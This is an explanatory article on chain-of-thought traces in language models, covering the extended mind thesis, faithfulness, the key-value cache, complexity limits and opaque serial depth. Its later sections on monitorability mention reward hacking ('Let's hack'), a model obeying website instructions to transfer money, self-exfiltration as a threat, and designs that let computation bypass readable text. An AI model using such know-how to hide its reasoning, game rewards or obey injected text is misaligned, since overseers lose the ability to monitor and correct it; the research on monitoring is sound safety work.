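# Chain-of-thought text as an external part of a language model's reasoning

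## What a reasoning trace is, and what it means for a mind to extend

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often get a problem wrong if they have to answer at once but right if they first write out the steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the model was first shown a similar problem with only its answer, it replied 27. When the similar problem also included the working, the model wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

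Researchers call the text a model writes before its answer a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. They disagree about what it is. It might be part of the model's thinking, much as some philosophers hold that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. Or it might be a description, perhaps a poor one, of computation inside the network.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or, in numbers, often groups of digits. GPT-5 cuts a long number into groups of three, so 1234567 reaches the network as 123, 456 and 7. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that, because of this grouping, GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when their number of digits is a multiple of three.

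A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it yields one new token. The input is the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step, including the user's question and everything the model has written so far. The new token joins the context, and the network runs again. So when the model wrote its final 9, the 3 was already in the context and only one small addition remained, while the model that answered 27 had no intermediate result to read.

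Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured how much this matters by running the same models with and without room to write. The tests included 800 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 23.1% of them when its whole reply was limited to 32 tokens and 91.1% when it could write up to 2,048. A larger model in the same family went from 39.9% to 93.8%. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that Kurtulush classed as needing few steps, written reasoning raised the small model's score by 4.6 percentage points on one set and not at all on the other. The high scores without reasoning may partly reflect questions that the models had already seen in training. Writing seems to help most when each step depends on the one before.

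### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had already suggested why. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass gives a hard problem no more computing time than an easy one. They let the model write in a "scratchpad" before answering, and trained it to add numbers of up to eight digits with the schoolbook method spelled out. For 29 + 57, the model learned to add 9 and 7, write 6 and carry 1, then add 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8. When they tested models on numbers of nine and ten digits, those with a scratchpad did better the larger they were, while those without one failed completely.

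Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without any training. They put worked problems, usually eight, into the prompt, and large models imitated the steps. The method helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Researchers later found that a plain request can be enough. In an example from the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a user asks for the answer "with the reasoning", the reply opens with a statement that it will go step by step, and ordinary next-word prediction produces the steps without a separate reasoning component.

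Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write at length before answering, even when nobody asks them to. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reward typically depends on the final result and not on the trace. Training then shapes the trace only through its contribution to a good answer, and nobody grades it on how accurately it describes the way the model reached that answer.

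The newest models can also do much more without the text. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models solved mathematics problems with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models in the tests was about six minutes.

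### Otto's notebook

Well before language models existed, philosophers were asking whether writing could be part of a mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) introduced the extended mind thesis, the claim that things outside the head can literally be parts of a mind.

Their best-known case is about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the address there and walks to 53rd Street too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a twin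 whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead. They hold that the two men have different beliefs, and that the only source of the difference is what is written in their notebooks.

The case rests on a general rule called the parity principle. Under this rule, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head. Whether something is cognitive therefore depends on its role rather than its location.

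Clark and Chalmers apply the rule to processes as well as beliefs. Their examples include using pen and paper for long multiplication and playing Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in the mind and about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits, which replaces some of the rotation they would otherwise have to imagine. Losing the button would make a player worse at the game, just as losing some part of the brain would.

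The thesis has conditions. For example, Otto must routinely rely on his notebook. It also has many critics. Sprevak (2019), in *Extended Cognition*, mentions the complaints that it counts far too much as part of the mind and that it confuses what affects thinking with what makes it up.

In a language model, the network corresponds to Otto's brain, and the text it writes and reads back corresponds to his notebook. But the notebook matters to the argument because Otto acts on what is in it, and nothing so far guarantees that a model uses its trace that way. Clark and Chalmers describe language as "not a mirror of our inner states but a complement to them", and a reasoning trace could turn out to be either.

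### Vehicles and reports

A vehicle of thought is the physical or symbolic thing that carries a thought or computation, as opposed to what the thought is about. The carried 1 in a long addition is a vehicle, and changing it to a 2 changes the sum. A report describes a process. It can be true or false, and the process can run without it.

The same marks on paper can be a vehicle, a report, both or neither, and ordinary life has examples of each:

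- **Vehicle only.** A Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on the rack until a word appears. The tiles carry part of the search, but they don't describe how the player thinks.
- **Report only.** A driver writes to an insurer to explain why she braked. The braking was over before she wrote a word, so the letter played no part in it, and she may be mistaken about her reasons.
- **Both.** A pupil does a long multiplication in an exam. The pupil needs the intermediate lines to reach the product, and the examiner can see from them how the pupil got there.
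- **Neither.** Someone doodles in a margin while on the phone.

A model's trace can contain all of these. The apple sum looks like the pupil's multiplication, because the next step needs the 3 and any reader can follow it. A polite opening phrase is probably a doodle. A trace can also resemble the driver's letter, when the network has already reached an answer and the text supplies a justification for it. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalization. In principle, a model might also write something that it goes on to use but that no human reader can understand, like the Scrabble tiles.

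The text's position relative to the answer rules out some of these possibilities. Text that comes after an answer can't have carried the computation behind it, so it is at best a report. When Wei and colleagues had a model answer first and reason afterwards, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Only text that comes before the answer can be a vehicle for the computation, though it may not be one.

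The two ideas are easy to confuse, and people confused them early on. Wei and colleagues recommended the chain of thought because it let a model spend more computation on harder problems and because it could show how the model might have reached its answer, though they allowed that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. The extra computation is a reason to call the text a vehicle of the model's reasoning, but not, by itself, a reason to trust the text as a report of that reasoning.

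In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) make this point with a thought experiment. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in, and between resets you may read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever helped you carry on, such as intermediate results, possibly in your own abbreviations, but not every calculation you did in your head. A visitor who read the board as a record of your thinking could badly misunderstand how you solved the problem, even though you could not have solved it without the board. Levy and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning tokens are likewise a state that makes the next step possible, not a log of the steps already taken.

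The whiteboard example shows that writing can be indispensable to reasoning and still be a poor report of it. It need not be a poor report, though, since the pupil's multiplication is a decent record of how the pupil worked. Only experiments on real models can settle how good a report real traces are.

### Four terms for judging a trace

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace states the factors and steps that produced the answer. A trace can be convincing without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

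Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's trace or actions can predict a chosen property of its behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly as how well people can tell, from any available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses the word to mean how far monitors can catch a system. A trace can leave out most of the computation and still be good enough for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often write in their traces that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack".

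Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, where a model cannot do a task without reasoning in text, and propensity, where it could do without the text but tends to write it anyway. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, attribute some of this reasoning in text to network design, because a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Anyone overseeing a model by reading its trace has reason to prefer necessity, because a tendency could disappear with the next round of training. But necessity does not guarantee that monitoring works. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where a model demonstrably needed its trace to reach the answer and the monitor still failed.

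Whether a trace is necessary depends on the model as much as on the task. The model that answered 27 seems to have needed its few lines about the apples. If GPT-6 Astra wrote the same lines today, it would almost certainly do so out of propensity rather than necessity.

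## How generated text carries a computation from one step to the next

A model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning runs its network about a thousand times, with the same parameters each time. A later run can build on an earlier one only if it has access to the earlier run's results. The text can carry results forward, but the computers that run these models also store many intermediate results that never appear in the text.

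### One turn of the loop

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) splits the loop into separate operations. Software first converts the user's words into tokens, each a number in a fixed list. The network takes in these numbers and computes a score for every token in the list, which amounts to the probability that the token comes next. A selection rule, the sampler, then picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the token with the highest score. Other samplers draw at random, so a token with a probability of 0.7 comes up about seven times in ten. Software appends the chosen token to the sequence, displays it as text and runs the network again. The loop repeats until the network produces an end token or the reply reaches its length limit.

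Suppose a model solving the cafeteria problem has written "23 - 20 =" and gives the token 3 a probability of 0.98. If the sampler picks 3, the context for the next step includes that token but not its probability.

Levy and colleagues put the loop into one line. Let S(0) be the user's input, S(k) the sequence of tokens after k turns, and M the network together with its sampler. Then

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

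where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end of the sequence. They treat M as a pure function, which always gives the same output for the same input and keeps nothing from one call to the next. A random sampler seems to break this rule, but they repair it by counting the random seed as part of the input. It follows that S(k) is all the next turn has to work with. If two different computations arrive at the same S(k), they continue identically from there (given the same seed).

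Levy and colleagues call this view State over Tokens. In their whiteboard analogy, the words on the board are the tokens, the forgetful solver is the network, and the ten seconds stand for the limited computation in one forward pass. They think the older word "scratchpad" is misleading because a person with a scratchpad also has a memory. They argue that for a language model, only the tokens last from one forward pass to the next.

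### Intermediate results without the method

Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a series that turns up in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To find the next number, you multiply the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last and so on through the whole list, and add up the products. The sixth number is therefore

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

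A function can extend a list of numbers by reading the numbers so far, calculating the next one and appending it. Given the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, it uses every number to calculate 42. If you erased the 5, the function would have to calculate it again before continuing. But the list doesn't show the multiplication and addition, and Levy and colleagues remark that it would be odd to call it an explanation of how the function got 42.

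A reader can't even tell from the list which method the function used. You can also produce the series by starting from 1 and multiplying by 1, 2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3 in turn, and a simple formula gives these multipliers. A function that worked this way would need only the latest number and its place in the list.

A function could also write less. Levy and colleagues describe one that computes two numbers per call and writes only the second, which would reach 42 in three calls and leave 1, 5 and 42 on the page. It would have to recompute the missing numbers each time. (They add a version that writes the series in code, which raises the separate matter of what the symbols mean.)

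A model can write out its working as well as its results. A trace that included the line of products above would give a reader much more information than the list alone, but it still would not show how the network multiplied 1 by 14. However detailed a trace is, the network performs some steps without writing them out.

### The key-value cache

The claim that only tokens last from turn to turn seems to conflict with how people run these models. As the network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Through a mechanism called attention, the network can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist gives the example of a model continuing "Fido is a". The word "a" alone gives no reason to expect "dog", so the network has to use the result of its earlier processing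 at the position of "Fido".

For each token, each layer computes a "key", which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which is the content that later tokens receive. Software normally keeps all the keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache, so information from earlier computation seems to persist between steps.

Levy and colleagues reply that the cache contains nothing the network couldn't recompute from the tokens. The reason, nostalgebraist explains, is that the network carries out the same computation whether it processes the tokens in parallel, as in training, or one by one, as in generation. This is also why training on finished texts teaches the network to write new ones. So if you delete the cache and run the whole text through the network again, you get the same entries back.

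In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six small models from four families generate 30 tokens with the key-value cache and 30 without it, using greedy decoding. The tokens were identical in every model. They also showed that the network computes keys and values by fixed operations from the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its results. Some layers use only a recent window of text, and rebuilding a key there also requires knowing the token's position in the window. Qasim and colleagues call the residual stream the sole state that carries information. This is compatible with the claim that generated text carries a computation from one step to the next, because the network computes the residual stream from the tokens.

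The text determines the network's activations, but they don't determine the next token when the sampler draws it at random. The result of the draw is available to later passes only through the token itself.

Activations can be important even if they can be recomputed from the text. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the user's question determines the whole trace, and if being recomputable made something unimportant, the trace would be unimportant too. Restoring the activations from the text takes much less work, though, because the network needs only a single pass over it, whereas recovering the trace from the question means generating it again token by token.

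The cache is also far larger than the text. In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, it takes up 136 kilobytes per token, while the token's ID number fits into three bytes. The text and the model's parameters together determine the cache's contents in principle, but nobody can work them out by reading.

Some of what a model's activations contain looks like intermediate results. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer that translates activations into the words they most resemble. In one example, a prompt asked Gemma-3-4B to think step by step and name the capital of the country where a celebrity was born. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the viewer ranked "Canberra" first. The model wrote "Australia" only later, as an apparent step toward the answer.

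Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried to use the content of a model's hidden states. They gave school-level word problems to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It solved 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. They then copied the activations of a single token from the reasoning run into the answer-only run, one layer at a time. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer, including some problems that the model had got wrong with written reasoning.

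That figure makes the method look more reliable than it is, because each problem allowed an attempt for every token in the trace at about half the layers. Copies from the middle layers succeeded 31.4% of the time on average. Copies of verbs worked much more often than copies of the numbers going into a sum, and tended to work by making the model write out new reasoning. Some of them may therefore have prompted the model to write out steps rather than given it a solution. But random numbers of the same overall size worked in only about a fifth of the cases where copying had succeeded, so the content of the activations mattered.

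*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a network computes results at one position that are useful at later ones. In "pre-caching", the network computes things it doesn't need yet because they will help later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports evidence from Gemma 2 that favours breadcrumbs. Under either explanation, later text can depend on these results. In *What's the plan?* (2026), changing activations early in a text changed a rhyme or an answer that came later, across many models.

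The whiteboard story therefore needs a small correction. On each return, the solver also gets back the thoughts that came with every word already on the board, though a visitor still sees only the board. These thoughts are the same each time because the same solver is reading the same words.

### Which way results can travel

However, the solver can't use the recovered thoughts freely. When the network processes a new token, each layer can draw only on what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so an early layer has access only to lightly processed results. Results can move forward in the text and up through the layers, but Korbak and colleagues point out that they can get back to an earlier layer only through the text. The network has to turn a result into a token, which then enters at the first layer like any other input.

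In the example from *MicroLens*, "Canberra" ranked first from layer 25 of 34 onward. Suppose the network had fully worked it out only at layer 25. The computation at a later token could then use it from layer 26, which leaves nine layers for the next step of the problem. That is too few if the step needs ten or more, but once the model writes "Canberra", all 34 layers can work on it.

A network's early layers can't read what its later layers computed for previous tokens, even though those results are already in memory when the next token begins. nostalgebraist traces this restriction to training. If the first layer could read what the last layer had stored for the previous token, the network would have to finish each token before starting the next, and it could no longer process a whole text in parallel. Parallel processing may account for most of the advantage that transformers, the type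 of network behind today's language models, have over older designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the restriction to define a measure of how much a model can compute without writing anything down.

### Text outside the network

The network produces scores for the next token. Ordinary software outside the network runs the sampler, keeps the list of tokens and decides how much of the list the network receives. If the list outgrows the maximum context, the software may drop the oldest part. Boman notes that an experimenter can insert, remove or corrupt tokens before the next forward pass. The network keeps no separate copy to check the list against, so as long as the software also recomputes the cache, the next pass processes the edited text like any other text.

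In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) stopped models from reasoning by inserting the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" where the reasoning would normally go. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models trained to imitate it, and the models went straight to an answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy with real reasoning was about 10% higher than with the inserted sentence for the smaller models, and about 5% higher for DeepSeek-R1.

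Tool results also reach the network as text in its context. A model with access to a calculator might write a request to multiply 4,817 by 392. The software recognises the request, runs the calculator and appends 1,888,264 to the context. On the next turn, the network can use this number exactly as if it had computed it. Web pages and the output of computer programs arrive in the same way, and some of them are harmful. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that wrote in its trace that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website.

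A memory file works over a longer period. The model writes notes, the software saves them, and days later it puts them into the context of a new conversation. If the text of the old conversation is gone, nobody can recompute the activations it produced. Only the notes carry over, so the original whiteboard analogy applies here without correction.

Some newer designs instead keep activations while the model stops reading the text. In *HybridThinker* (2026), the network processes a fixed set of special "memory tokens" after each reasoning step, and their cache entries serve as a compressed summary of the step. The step's own entries are discarded a few steps later. *AbridgeKV* (2026) does something similar for every block of 512 tokens. A person can still read the full trace if the software keeps it, but later tokens draw on the summary, so editing an old passage would not affect them unless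 the software also rebuilt the summary. Running the plain text through the network in the usual way would not restore the model's earlier state either. The claim that tokens are the sole carrier of the computation holds for the standard loop, but developers can build systems that work differently.

### Attention heads that read the text back

Researchers have studied which of the available earlier tokens the network actually reads, mostly by examining its attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head has its own learned pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on.

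This is clearest in very small networks. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained models with two layers and one head per layer on tasks such as parity, which means determining whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the model writes a running answer after each digit: 1, 1, 0, 1. The third answer depends on the second answer and the third input digit. The head in the first layer finds the marker at the end of the input, which lets the network work out how far along it is. The head in the second layer fetches the third input digit. No head has to fetch the previous answer, because it is the latest token, which the network is already processing. The rest of the second layer combines the fetched digit with the previous answer.

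Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes iteration heads as attending to the model's own earlier output, but in the original circuit the second head attends to the input. In both descriptions, the written answer carries the running result. The reading mechanism is separate from the rule the network applies. When Cabannes and colleagues retrained only the last part of the second layer in a model trained to copy digits, the model learned parity perfectly with the same heads.

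Llama-2 7B, a larger model, seems to use its own text as one source among several, and more for some steps than for others. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave it puzzles about invented creatures, such as whether Max is bright if tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. The model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on. Dutta and colleagues identified which of the model's 1,024 attention heads supplied each next word and traced where those heads had got it. For steps that draw a conclusion, such as "Max is a tumpus", some heads took the word from sentences the model had just written, while others took it from the question. For steps that repeat a fact, the heads had to take the word from the question, because it wasn't in the model's text yet.

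Zhang and colleagues found attention heads in the middle layers of small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 that follow the reasoning trace while the model writes its final answer. Their attention starts near the beginning of the trace and moves forward as the answer proceeds, often stopping near words like "wait", where the model began checking its earlier work. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports the same forward movement, averaged over 100 correctly solved problems.

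Attention alone is weak evidence that a model uses its reasoning text, because a head may attend to a stretch of text regardless of its content. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared attention to real traces with attention to shuffled ones. In a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the difference was at most 6 percentage points, which suggests that position mattered more than content. The difference was 7 to 19 points in DeepSeek-R1, and 7 to 15 points in the mid-sized Qwen3-8B, even where the reasoning made no difference to Qwen3-8B's answer.

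Zhang and colleagues therefore also changed the activations at key tokens in the reasoning, which could flip the final answer. In those models, at least on the controlled problems they used, the answer depended on information that the heads passed on.

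## Why long computations must pass through the text

The studies of attention suggest that some models use the text they have written, but not that they need to. The argument that they need to starts from the fixed number of layers in a network, which lets one forward pass do many computations in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups in a row hold the objects A, B, C, D and E, and you get a list of swaps. If the list begins "1 and 2, 2 and 4, 1 and 5", the row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, then to BDCAE, then to EDCAB. Working this way is serial because each step needs the result of the one before. By contrast, counting how many swaps involve cup 1 can be done in parallel. A thousand helpers could each check one swap at the same time, and you would only have to add up their answers.

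Helpers can speed up the swapping too. One works out the combined effect of the first two swaps, another that of the next two, and so on, and then they combine those results in pairs. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds this way, and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it does grow, while the number of layers in a network stays the same. Counting doesn't cause this problem for a transformer, because an attention head can average over the whole input in one go. (With four objects or fewer, a trick reduces the swaps to counting. With five, nobody has found one.)

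In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task, allowing any rearrangement of the five objects at each step. Models that had to answer immediately mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. Those that wrote down the arrangement after every step solved the task with only a few layers. Each forward pass only had to apply one rearrangement to the latest written result.

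To check whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without getting them back as input. These models did much worse. Shallow models trained this way did handle moderately long inputs well when the task was adding numbers modulo 7, which a transformer can do in parallel.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

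Theorists study these limits by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in some values and outputs one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth is therefore the number of steps the computation takes if any number of gates can run at once.

Researchers have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. These problems can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates may take any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. The result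 assumes that the numbers inside the network have just enough digits to represent a position in the text. If the number of digits stays constant as the text grows, the transformer loses the equivalent of majority gates and can't even tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through lists of every length without writing intermediate text. This would be true however the transformer was trained, and even if it were made wider as the lists got longer.

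### What written steps add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing the value of one gate at each step. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the question or the text written so far, and the rest of the network computes the new value. Writing that value makes it available to the first layer at later steps. Wei and colleagues had found that a model prompted to write only dots did no better than one that answered directly. Li and colleagues see their theorem as an explanation, since dots carry no results back to the first layer.

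How much a model gains from writing out steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared several rates of growth in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the model gains very little, and they could name no concrete problem on which it would help. Li and colleagues give an intuitive reason. If an input has 1,000 tokens and the model may write ten steps, each a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. A shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written.

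With about n steps for an input of length n, a transformer can do any task that a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. One such task is tracking the order of five objects, where the states are the 120 possible orders. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For example, about n² steps are enough to find out whether a network of one-way streets connects one place to another. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that running a large model for so many steps would probably be impractical.

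Their proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one square at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. Because the text contains no copy of the tape, the network has to work out what is on the current square. It adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the most recent step when the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this reconstruction as the difficult part of the proof.

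The gains never run out. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for any reasonable function r(n) of at least n and any ε above zero. CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) written steps, and the symbol ⊊ means that the set on the right contains everything on the left and more. Some problems that are out of reach with n steps are therefore solvable with n^1.01. Earlier results could only separate n steps from n⁹. Le and colleagues sharpened them by padding inputs with dummy symbols, so that the same number of steps counts as fewer relative to the input's length. Their result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the one about five objects.

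The constructions in these proofs use idealised transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, each attention head averages equally over the tokens that match best and ignores all others. The theorems also concern whether suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta regard relating such results to trained models as a central challenge for the field. Because the theorems are about inputs of every length, they don't establish the length at which a particular model will start to need the text. A network with 60 layers might well handle 30 swaps without writing out intermediate steps.

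### The longest path through a transformer

Korbak and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fact that results can return to earlier layers only through the text. Gemma 3-4B, for example, has 34 layers. When it writes a trace of 10,000 tokens, a chain of computation that stays inside the network can pass through at most 34 layers, even if it runs from the first token to the last, because moving to a later token doesn't return it to an earlier layer. A chain that goes through the text can pass through all 34 layers for every token, or 340,000 in total.

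"Chain of Thought Monitorability" concludes that current models have the externalized reasoning property, meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand that text by default. The network's design supports the claim about working memory, but the claim about understanding rests on training, because a model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing tends to use words as people do.

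Korbak and colleagues think this matters for safety because many of the most serious harms, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, probably require a lot of planning. If the planning is too long for a forward pass, some of it has to appear in the trace. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can do between one token and the next. Networks differ in what goes into a layer, and it isn't clear whether a step such as normalization, which rescales a list of numbers, should count as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead. Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. They define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest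 circuit that computes the same thing. They limit the circuit's size because otherwise a shallow circuit could replace any amount of reasoning with a huge table of answers.

They work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- **First hidden layer: 2.** Each unit multiplies the input by a parameter, which takes one round. Another round turns negative results into zero.
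- **Second hidden layer: 4.** Each unit multiplies its four inputs by parameters in one round, adds up the four products in two rounds (two pairs, then the two sums), and turns a negative result into zero in one more.
- **Output: 3.** The output takes one round of multiplication and two of addition.

The total depth is 9. Units in the same layer work at the same time, so a wider layer adds depth only by making the sums longer. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes just 10 rounds.

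Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through a readable point. To calculate it, you treat generating a whole text as one large circuit, with a copy of the network for every token, and mark which points are readable. In a standard transformer every token is readable, so the longest unreadable path is a single forward pass, however many tokens the model writes.

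For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 for the 1B model, 6,206 for the 4B, 8,754 for the 12B and 11,662 for the 27B. The bound for the 1B model comes from the formula 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. Only four of the model's 26 layers attend to the whole context, and each of them adds up T numbers twice, taking log₂ T rounds each time. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds 8 to a bound of more than 4,000.

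Most of the rounds go into adding up and normalizing long lists of numbers, and the 1B model uses well over 100 rounds for one layer. These figures therefore don't mean that a small model can take thousands of reasoning steps unseen.

In general, the depth of a transformer grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T is the length of the text in tokens, and D is the number of activations per token in each layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling T or D barely changes it.

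### Designs that bypass the text

Other designs let results go through more computation before they reach a readable point. The formulas below are from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where C is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Where results can go without being written | Depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers and forward to later tokens | L(log T + log D) |
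| Recurrent network | The same, but each token updates a running state | (L + T) log D |
| Latent chain of thought | Also back to the first layer | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Memory of stored activations | Also into later conversations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network keeps a running state and updates it token by token, so a computation can get longer with every token of text. How much longer depends on the kind of update. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, has an equivalent parallel form that needs a logarithmic number of extra rounds. This form works much like the helpers who combined the swaps in pairs. Because depth refers to the shallowest possible circuit, Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even if the software runs it one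 token at a time.

In a latent chain of thought, the network feeds its final activations straight back in as the next input, without having to choose a token. The experimental method COCONUT works this way. If nobody can read the activations, 1,000 such steps multiply the depth of unreadable computation by 1,000. For a network like Gemma 3 1B, that would raise the bound on this depth from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

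Memory that stores activations can remove the limit. A model can read its saved activations in a later conversation, process them further and save the result, continuing one unreadable computation indefinitely. Notes saved as ordinary text don't remove the limit.

A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it writes each token, and running all of them k times multiplies the depth by k. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) contrasts this with a classic recurrent network, in which a hidden state builds up over the whole text. However, the difference depends on how the loops store their results. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) considers a published design in which several loops share space in the key-value cache. If the model runs ten loops per token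 but has only five slots, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. When the next token's first loop reads that slot, it gets the results of the previous token's sixth loop, which have reached an early stage without passing through the text. The longest unreadable path therefore grows with every token. The model still has to write tokens, but they could be meaningless filler.

### What counts as readable

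All these figures depend on which points in the computation count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, by Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), shows how much this can matter. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. From one revision to the next, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it assigns high probability.

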